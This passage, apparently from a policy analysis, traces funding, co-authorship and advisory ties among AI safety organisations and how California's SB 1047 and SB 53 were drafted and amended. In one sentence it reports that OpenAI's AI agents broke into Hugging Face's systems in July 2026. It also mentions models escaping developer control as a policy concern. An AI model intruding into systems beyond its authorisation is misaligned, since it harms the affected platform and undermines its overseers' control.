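The May paper links its five organisations in ten pairs. The July paper also links ten pairs, but three of them (those among Google DeepMind, OpenAI and GovAI) are already in the May paper. The network therefore has 17 of 21 possible links. The missing four are Anthropic–Microsoft, Anthropic–Cohere, ARC–Microsoft and ARC–Cohere.

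Betweenness centrality measures how often an organisation lies on the shortest route between two others. For an organisation v, the formula is:

B(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes between organisations s and t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those routes that pass through v. The sum runs over every pair that does not include v.

The shortest routes from Anthropic to Microsoft have two steps and pass through Google DeepMind, OpenAI or GovAI. GovAI lies on one of these three routes, so this pair adds 1/3 to its score. The other three pairs without a direct link also add 1/3 each. Pairs with a direct link add nothing, because their shortest route passes through no other organisation. GovAI's score is therefore 4/3, or about 1.33. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the same score, and the other four organisations score zero. To compare networks of different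 sizes, researchers usually divide the score by the number of pairs among the other organisations, which is 15 here and gives GovAI about 0.09.

A high score means that an organisation's staff wrote with groups that did not write with each other, so the organisation was well placed to carry ideas between them, though it may never have done so. An organisation with a score of zero can still matter a great deal. ARC scores zero in this example, although Anthropic's policy drew on ARC's ideas and advice, which do not appear in author lists.

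The score also depends on which organisations the analyst includes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the University of Toronto each had a researcher on both papers. With them included, there are five routes between each pair of organisations that lack a direct link, and GovAI's score falls from 1.33 to 0.8, though GovAI itself has not changed. Long author lists also distort the results. A paper from five organisations creates ten links, while a paper from two creates one, so some analysts give each link less weight when a paper has more authors.

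Coding authors by their later employers also distorts the network. Coding Leung this way in the original seven-organisation network would leave OpenAI in place through its other authors, but it would put the UK AI Safety Institute on both papers and give it the same score as GovAI. Britain did not announce that institute until November 2023, months after both papers came out. Researchers should therefore keep the employer printed on the paper and record later moves in a separate, dated list.

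### Grants from Open Philanthropy

GovAI and ARC are the only nonprofits in that small network, and both received money from Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the grant-maker to give away their fortune, and it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts its total giving at $7 billion and its expected giving for 2026 at $2 billion, much of it for causes such as global health and animal welfare. By October 2023 it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

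The funder publishes many of its grants. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records $5.5 million for RAND in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. Four more grants followed, and RAND's president, Matheny, could spend all of this money at his discretion. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records $2.8 million for GovAI, on top of ten earlier grants.

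| Recipient | Amount | Dates | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 | Washington Examiner |
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million | November 2025 | TNW |
| RAND | at least $32 million | from April 2023 | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| GovAI | at least $15.8 million | 2020 to June 2025 | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| Rethink Priorities, for AI governance | $2.7 million | 2022 | Semafor |
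| ARC | $1.5 million | mostly November 2022 | Open Philanthropy |

The ARC grants are the smallest in the table, but the larger one came about ten months before ARC Evals, then part of ARC, published its account of responsible scaling. CSET, which employed Matheny and Buchanan before they entered government, got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy in the years shown. Redwood's grant came after California enacted SB 53, so it cannot have affected that law. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in two groups, Redwood and METR, to investigate.

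As the Washington Examiner points out, donors often support people who already agree with them, so a grant does not show that the donor changed anyone's mind. Grants do help explain why these groups, rather than others with different priorities, had the staff to write papers and advise governments.

### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government. In its call for applicants, it offered training and full funding for 6- or 12-month placements in congressional offices, executive agencies and think tanks, starting in 2022. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a similar programme, received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A job notice at Rutgers lists Horizon's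 terms as one or two years of funding and a salary from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience.

The programme became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published an investigation into it. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. A fourth had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

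Lazzaro says these arrangements are legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets outside organisations lend staff to the government. In Buchanan's case, the documents show that Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits while he was at the White House, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore bore the cost, even though his think tank depended on Open Philanthropy. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also noted that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

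Politico's findings are good evidence that people with a shared funder had access to the offices working on federal AI law, but much weaker evidence about the laws that now exist. Congress did not pass Blumenthal's licensing plan, and the frontier AI statutes came from California, New York and Illinois. Buchanan's best-known work was on restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which is separate from safety frameworks.

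### RAND and the 2023 executive order

There is direct evidence of drafting in one federal case, President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required developers of certain powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and safety test results. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to ask what part RAND had played in the order. His letter draws heavily on a Politico article from December 2023. Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been especially involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duties.

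Days before the president signed the order, Matheny had said that RAND helped to draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND therefore contributed to the order, but it is unclear how much of its wording survived. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This match doesn't prove that RAND shaped the order, because Alstott testified only six weeks before it was signed and may have been recommending ideas that were already in the White House draft.

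Cruz opposed the order, and his letter contains errors. He described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, but Matheny had stepped down in December 2023. Matheny was still a trustee when Biden signed the order, however. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune.

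### Developers' money and their investors' money

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. The Washington Examiner reports that his stake had grown to about $500 million by 2025 and that he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer ended his personal interest in the shares, though the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

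An Open Philanthropy grant to GovAI after early 2021 was money from an Anthropic investor, Dustin Moskovitz. This tied GovAI to Anthropic, but more loosely than a payment from the company would have, because Anthropic had no say in the grant and Moskovitz's wealth came mainly from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so its first grants there had no such tie.

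Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Berger also mentioned that the OpenAI Foundation had hired his colleague Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease.

Future donations will be harder to classify. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that these pledges were together worth $37.8 billion. A funding round that May valued the company at $900 billion, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might serve as the company's external reviewers. Those gifts would come from individuals, but the donors'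 wealth depends on the company under review. TNW adds that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

### What evaluators accept from developers

Evaluators have had to decide how much of this money to refuse. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but its ban on donations from their employees is newer. Barnes, writing as METR's head in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, said it was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes all frontier company employees, and METR also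 refuses donations made at their direction.

Free access to models is the large exception. METR uses developers' models without charge for evaluations, research and engineering, under what it calls "significant free tokens". METR had also acknowledged compute credits and non-public access in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. Donors could in principle pay for the tokens, but nobody can buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refuses.

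METR names The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute among its donors. Its list does not include Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". A small part of METR's income comes from the European AI Office, which oversees AI developers and has contracted METR to help assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

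Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in larger and older industries. A paid evaluator has a reason to keep its client happy, but an unpaid one has to find donors, and in AI safety many of the potential donors work for the developers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety and two other research nonprofits, FAR AI and MIRI, had published no policy on donations from developers' employees.

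### Political spending in 2026

Developers and their staff also donate directly to political groups and campaigns. By March 2026 Anthropic had donated $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Those candidates included Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic's employees had separately given $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores, California state senator Scott Wiener and two other candidates, according to Transformer's count of federal records. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000, more than their income that year, to Bores, Wiener and similar causes.

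Wiener and Bores had each sponsored a frontier AI law, so these are financial ties between a developer's staff and legislators whose laws regulate it. Money given in 2026 came too late to influence SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The timing doesn't fully rule out influence on the RAISE Act, because New York was still amending it until late March 2026.

Leading the Future is on the other side. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that it spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres and hundreds of thousands of dollars on Representative Rob Menendez. The newsletter describes the PAC as backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but the OpenAI donor it names is the company's president, Greg Brockman. A company's president can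 give personal money to causes the company does not fund, so any count should list the two separately.

A donor's side in an election does not determine its position on a particular bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, expressed support only after the bill had passed, and another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

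These sums are small compared with ordinary corporate lobbying. Lazzaro puts the combined federal lobbying of Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon in 2022 at almost $69 million, though that covered all their issues, from taxes to antitrust.

### Ties that outsiders cannot check

Author lists, federal campaign donations and many foundation grants are public. Other ties are only partly disclosed. METR names many of its donors on its website but gives no amounts there, and does not state the value of the free tokens it receives. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to a small closed group, and covers METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since developers would not show unreleased models to an evaluator that leaked, but it also prevents outsiders from verifying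 a full list of METR's contacts with developers or legislators.

Shareholdings are even harder to trace. A former employee who moves to a nonprofit may keep shares in the developer, and private employers generally do not have to disclose this. Unlike super PACs, political nonprofits such as Build American AI usually do not have to name their donors.

Outsiders also cannot learn much about the Senate fellows' work. Buchanan's appointment became public because the Freedom of Information Act covers parts of the executive branch. The act does not apply to Congress, so a journalist cannot use it to find out which passages, if any, the fellows drafted.

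## Advocacy groups as bill sponsors in SB 1047

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047 and had a recognised part in writing it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in California in February 2024, five months after he announced his intent bill, SB 294. It went further than even Anthropic would accept. The legislature softened it over the summer, partly as Anthropic had proposed, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

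### Who wrote the bill

Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, according to a New York Times account cited by Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, in August 2024 that after publishing the intent bill, Wiener looked for organisations that could turn it into detailed legislation and contacted the three future sponsors. Calvin said they added more technical detail.

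Gorrell (2024), in the online publication Pirate Wires, reports that Wiener first contacted the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The center set up the Action Fund partly in response to requests like his, to do policy work that a charity could not. Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill.

Gorrell, a critic, concluded that the fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin had said on a podcast in May that the sponsors gave technical advice but "Wiener and his staff made the final call". These accounts can both be true, since Gorrell was describing who supplied the content and Calvin who had authority over it. Astral Codex Ten, which took the opposite side from Gorrell, also attributed much of the bill's detail to the sponsors. Wiener described earlier changes to the bill as ones "I made".

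No public record shows which sponsor proposed which clause. The bill's February text included a uniform public price list for access to large models and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Economic Security California Action may have proposed both, since they fit its interest in corporate power better than the other sponsors' interest in catastrophic risk.

### What the bill required

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, depended on two definitions. A "hazardous capability" was one that would make any of these harms significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same damage from a model acting on its own in ways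 that would be criminal for a human, or other threats of similar severity. A "positive safety determination" was a developer's finding that it could reasonably exclude such a capability, with a margin for safety.

Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could exclude a hazardous capability. If it could, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. If not, it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and test the model after training. If the developer still could not exclude a hazardous capability after testing, it had to put safeguards in place before release, and it could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

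This is the if-then structure of a responsible scaling policy, except that the state would also read and enforce it. Under the bill, much as under Anthropic's policy, a model's danger depended on what it added to what people could already do without it. The bill's definition of a protocol began with the words "documented technical and organizational protocols", which California later enacted in SB 53. The phrase in SB 53 therefore probably came directly from the earlier bill rather than from Anthropic's 2023 announcement.

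Calvin described SB 1047 as taking companies' voluntary commitments, naming those made at the White House and in Seoul, and "actually instantiating them into law". The White House commitments of July 2023 could have influenced the February draft, but the Seoul commitments came too late, in May 2024. In the White House commitments, seven companies promised security testing before release, some of it by independent experts, and protection for unreleased model weights.

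The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version that passed, drops both February definitions. It instead requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which covers much the same disasters.

| Duty | As introduced | As passed | Counterpart in company frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training, or similar ability | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost | Different: companies mostly set thresholds by capability |
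| Written protocol | Copy to a state agency | Redacted copy published; full copy open to the Attorney General | Yes |
| Testing | For hazardous capabilities | For the ability to cause critical harm | Yes |
| Halting | No training or release while an unreasonable risk remains | No release, and no use beyond training and evaluation, while such a risk remains | Yes, in stricter policies such as Anthropic's |
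| Shutdown | Ability to stop every copy in a person's control | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | Partly: conditions for halting, but no duty to the state |
| Audits | By third parties "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Partly: some outside testing, no compulsory audit |
| Liability | Penalties up to 10 per cent of development cost, 30 per cent for repeats; damages; deletion of the model | Penalties up to 10 or 30 per cent of computing cost, after harm or imminent risk; damages | No |
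| State agency | New Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency | No |

SB 1047 went furthest beyond company practice in the duties that also applied to outsiders. It required cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to check what they planned to do with it. The bill also gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

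Wiener took the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order. In a statement to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, he defended it by saying that no model had yet been trained with that much computation. He argued that safety tests by developers and independent auditors had found warning signs that much larger models might be hazardous. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the threshold would be obsolete within a year, and that size was a poor guide to risk because small models could be more dangerous than large ones.

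The coalition also said the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they would have to prove a model safe before training it, but could only test it by training it. The committee pointed out that this misread the bill, which only required a developer to determine *whether* it could rule out the danger. Most developers probably could not, and would then train the model under safeguards. But the committee agreed with the critics that parts of the wording were too vague.

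### The Gray Swan dispute

The audit requirement led to an accusation of conflict of interest against Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was one of the bill's most prominent advocates. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) reported in June that Hendrycks was also safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. In July, Gray Swan, a start-up Hendrycks had co-founded, announced its public launch with two AI safety products. Gorrell argued that the bill would create a market for such products, and that Hendrycks could profit from rules he had helped draft as his company's tools became the standard for compliance.

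Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits were like those of an accounting firm, which would check whether a developer had done what it said, not whether its testing was good enough. Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Gorrell answered that an auditor would still need test data, which a tool like Gray Swan's could supply. Gray Swan then stated that it would never be a compliance auditing company and that its business did not depend on the bill. It said Hendrycks would give up his whole stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune (2024) also reported his promise to divest.

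The drafting history weakens the charge. In February the bill called for outside audits only where appropriate, though it also required the new state agency to accredit third parties that could certify developers. Another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, asked for stronger auditing in April, and the Senate committee suggested that Wiener consider it. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed making the audits compulsory from 2028. The sponsors may have encouraged this in private, but the requirement was not in the original draft they helped write.

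Hendrycks's comparison with accountants was only partly right, however. Under the final text, auditors had to assess compliance with every safety duty, including the duty to take reasonable care, and they probably could not do that without judging the quality of the tests. A stricter law would also have raised demand for testing tools, no matter who did the audits. Hendrycks therefore had a real conflict of interest while he held the shares, including when he testified for the bill on 2 July, but there is no evidence that it changed any clause of the bill.

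### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company agreed that frontier developers should have a safety protocol, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. It called these requirements the bill's "safety core" and compared them to its own responsible scaling policy and the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. It said it would support the bill only if the legislature made every change it asked for.

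Anthropic mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Its own policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities even after months of drafting. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would probably get the standards wrong. The company proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would punish a developer only if it was dishonest about its protocol or failed to have or follow one, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

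The weakness of deterrence is that it works through lawsuits after a disaster, when the harm may be far larger than any company could pay for. But while Anthropic's proposal asked for lighter rules, it also meant accepting liability for what other people did with its models.

Wiener's amendments came on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Action Fund, lists them. Its table compares Anthropic's six main requests and nine smaller ones with the text that passed.

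| Anthropic's request | Text that passed | Granted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Penalties only after harm or imminent risk, but the Attorney General can seek injunctions for any violation | Partly |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Added | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but its main powers moved to the Government Operations Agency and the board grew from five members to nine | Partly |
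| Remove uniform pricing | Removed | Yes |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Still covers any unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no law is broken | No |
| Relax the demand for exact, reproducible tests | Details due before release instead of before training, but outsiders must still be able to replicate the tests | Partly |
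| Let outsiders test a model before the required testing is complete | Use for "reasonable evaluation" exempted | Yes |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | Yes |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from critical harms, and drop the catch-all category | Catch-all kept; no such exclusion | No |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the agency | Adopted, with a copy to the Attorney General | Yes |
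| Drop contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors kept, but they can use the developer's reporting system | Partly |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, without the 10 per cent alternative | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Deletion no longer named as a remedy; storage not mentioned | Partly |
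| Allow 15 days to report incidents, up from 72 hours | 72 hours kept | No |

The final text met five of the fifteen requests in full, six in part and four not at all. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes Wiener as saying that the amendments "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". His statement and the close match between the requests and the final text are good evidence that the letter changed the bill.

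It is weaker evidence for any single change. Both startups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rule, and Calvin told 80,000 Hours that California's budget deficit was another reason to drop the new agency. Some of the August changes made the bill stricter in ways Anthropic had not asked for. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresented a material fact could face a civil penalty.

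On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain. It valued the requirement to publish a protocol because some developers still had none, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It also thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

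Anthropic still worried that binding audit rules and injunctions could let the state enforce too much before any harm had occurred. It also criticized the bill's supporters for paying attention to such side effects only "very late in the process". Its letter does not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

Anthropic judged SB 1047 more harshly in 2025, when its endorsement of SB 53 criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This is hard to reconcile with its 2024 letter to Newsom, which described the required protocols as flexible policies whose details were up to the companies. The 2025 criticism better fits the bill's audits, shutdown requirement and customer checks, which were more prescriptive.

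### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and a range of trade associations opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, they predicted that it would hold back innovation and make California and the United States less competitive, because it regulated how companies develop models instead of the harms that follow from their use. OpenAI added that risks such as biological weapons were a matter of national security and so should be handled by the federal government. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

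A rule about the use of AI, rather than its development, leaves developers free to experiment and puts the burden on whoever causes the harm. But it comes too late if someone steals a dangerous model or the model escapes its developer's control before anyone has put it to use. SB 1047's security and shutdown duties addressed those cases.

The August amendments did little to quiet the opposition. Four days after Wiener announced them, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Calvin thought many opponents cared less about the bill's details than about the precedent, and wanted to stop California before other states followed. He also complained that large companies asking for regulation often mean a rule that makes the rest of the industry do what they already do.

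Anthropic already had a published policy and had told Wicks that following it was a reasonable burden, so that complaint applies to part of what the company wanted, but not to the liability it proposed for itself. Calvin credited Anthropic with engaging with the text in detail.

In his veto, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risk of their use, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. He argued that it would miss smaller models in dangerous settings and overregulate large ones in harmless settings. He also preferred federal regulation. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made the argument about size and cost in April, and OpenAI had argued for federal regulation in August, but both arguments were too common to show where Newsom got them.

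Anthropic's letter had much more effect on the bill's text than on whether it became law. Granting all fifteen of the letter's requests would not have answered the first objection, because the company had accepted the size threshold and asked only that the state be able to raise it.

Size cannot fully explain the veto, either. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bills differ more in what they require. SB 53 followed a report by a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "much narrower" and focused on transparency. A crude threshold matters less in SB 53 because the main duty is to publish a document, whereas SB 1047 could have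 required a developer to hold back a model.

SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and excludes contractors from its whistleblower protections. Anthropic had asked for both in a July 2024 letter but did not fully get either at the time. The committee lists the change on contractors among those made "to address opposition concerns", without naming a company, so the match does not show that Anthropic's letter led to these provisions.

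## From an expert report to statute in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with the bill's author that "Safety protocols must be adopted", but he wanted California to base them on an empirical study of how AI systems were developing. That month he asked three experts to prepare a report. Senator Scott Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto.

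The successive drafts of SB 53 show that it was only partly a plan that experts wrote and legislators carried out. Some of the bill is older than the report, one provision goes against the report's advice, and the legislature removed the outside audits that would have been the strongest check on what companies report about themselves.

### The working group and its advice

The three experts were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft on 18 March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

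*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors, all affiliated with Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie or Harvard. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. All 23 wrote in a personal capacity.

Another 24 people reviewed the draft. None is listed as affiliated with a developer, but several had helped to create the field's terms. Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had co-written the July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, and Yoshua Bengio had co-written the May 2023 paper on dangerous capability evaluations. The acknowledgements don't show whether the reviewers' comments changed the draft. The working group then invited comments from the public.

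The report did not endorse or oppose any bill. It set out eight principles and called its general approach "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and a state can use that knowledge by requiring them to disclose how they acquire data, manage risks, secure their models and test them before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. Developers were disclosing little of this. In a 2024 transparency index that Bommasani and his fellow author Percy Liang had helped create, major companies scored an average of 47 per cent on risks and 31 per cent on measures to reduce them.

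The report called disclosure "often insufficient" on its own. For verification, it favoured protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Its examples included tobacco and oil companies, which had misrepresented important evidence while governments were deciding what to do, but it said it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

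Much of the report's evidence that AI risks were growing came from the developers. Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI thought its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Both companies were measuring their models against capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The report therefore drew on the frameworks both as a practice for the state to build on and as a source of evidence that the state should act.

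### The authors' industry ties

The affiliations on the title page are incomplete, and a similar omission had already drawn criticism. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an earlier article with 17 authors, argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. In February 2025, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell found in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A note added to the article in October 2024 had said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not identify them.

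The article and the California report have five authors in common. Two more of the article's authors reviewed the California draft.

| Person | Part in the California report | Company tie that Casper and colleagues identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-lead | Co-founder of World Labs |
| Percy Liang | Senior adviser | Co-founder of Together AI |
| Ion Stoica | Reviewer | Co-founder of Databricks and Anyscale |
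| Rishi Bommasani | Lead writer | None |
| Daniel Ho | Senior adviser | None |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser | None |
| Arvind Narayanan | Reviewer | None |
| Joelle Pineau | None | Vice president of AI research at Meta |
| Gaël Varoquaux | None | Co-founder of :probabl |

The criticism of the article therefore also applies to the California report, which lists only university posts for Li, Liang and Stoica. Legislators were about to rely on the report, so they had good reason to want to know about the companies.

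There is little sign that these ties changed the advice. The report warned against basing thresholds on a company's size, even though Li and Liang had founded start-ups and might have wanted the law to spare small companies. Its reason was that small developers such as China's DeepSeek could also build risky models. Pineau, the only person in the table who worked for a leading frontier developer, had no listed role in the report.

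Casper and colleagues also feared that calls for more evidence would become an excuse for delay, as such calls had in the debates over tobacco and climate change. They accepted that uncertainty can justify postponing limits on what developers may do with their systems, but thought it was also a reason to adopt rules that produce information. They listed 15 such measures.

The California authors came close to this position. They counted simulations, theory and historical comparisons as evidence, and pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do. SB 53 included versions of at least six of the 15 measures: risk assessments, plans for reducing risk, descriptions of security, public access to redacted documents, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Song for discussions, so the two groups were in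 contact.

### From the report to the July amendments

In April 2025 SB 53 did not mention safety frameworks. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes a bill with two parts, whistleblower protection and the CalCompute computing cluster, both carried over from SB 1047. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action were already its sponsors. The committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May.

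Wiener added most of the law's present structure on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. His amendments would require large developers to publish a safety protocol, release a transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic had published its own proposal for transparency rules the day before. The amendments were probably not a response to it, because they were too long to draft in a day, but the company and the bill's drafters may have exchanged ideas earlier.

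The sponsors presented the new bill as an application of the report. In a letter that the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched the bill to four of the report's recommendations, on safety practices, testing before release, incident reports and whistleblowers. The bill does resemble the report, but its whistleblower section was there before the final report came out. The table also includes the changes that an Assembly committee made on 16 July.

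| Working group's advice | SB 53 in July | SB 53 as passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose safety and security practices | Protocol published "in specific detail" | Framework describing the developer's approach |
| Disclose tests, including outside testers' access and independence | Results, with testers' access, independence and restrictions | Summaries, with the extent of outside involvement |
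| Disclose the safety case for a model | Reasons for releasing the model | No such duty |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Reports to the Attorney General | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report risky but lawful conduct | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on severe risks |
| Use independent risk assessments | Annual audits from 2030 | No required audit |
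| Make thresholds easy to update | Attorney General may change them | Department of Technology may recommend changes |
| Avoid thresholds based on company size | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |

The closest match concerns outside testers. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access testers had, whether the developer was paying them, and whether they were free to publish what they found. The July bill required developers to disclose nearly the same list, though most of it was gone by September. Such a specific match is better evidence of borrowing than the sponsors' broader comparisons, since many people had already called for transparency and incident reports.

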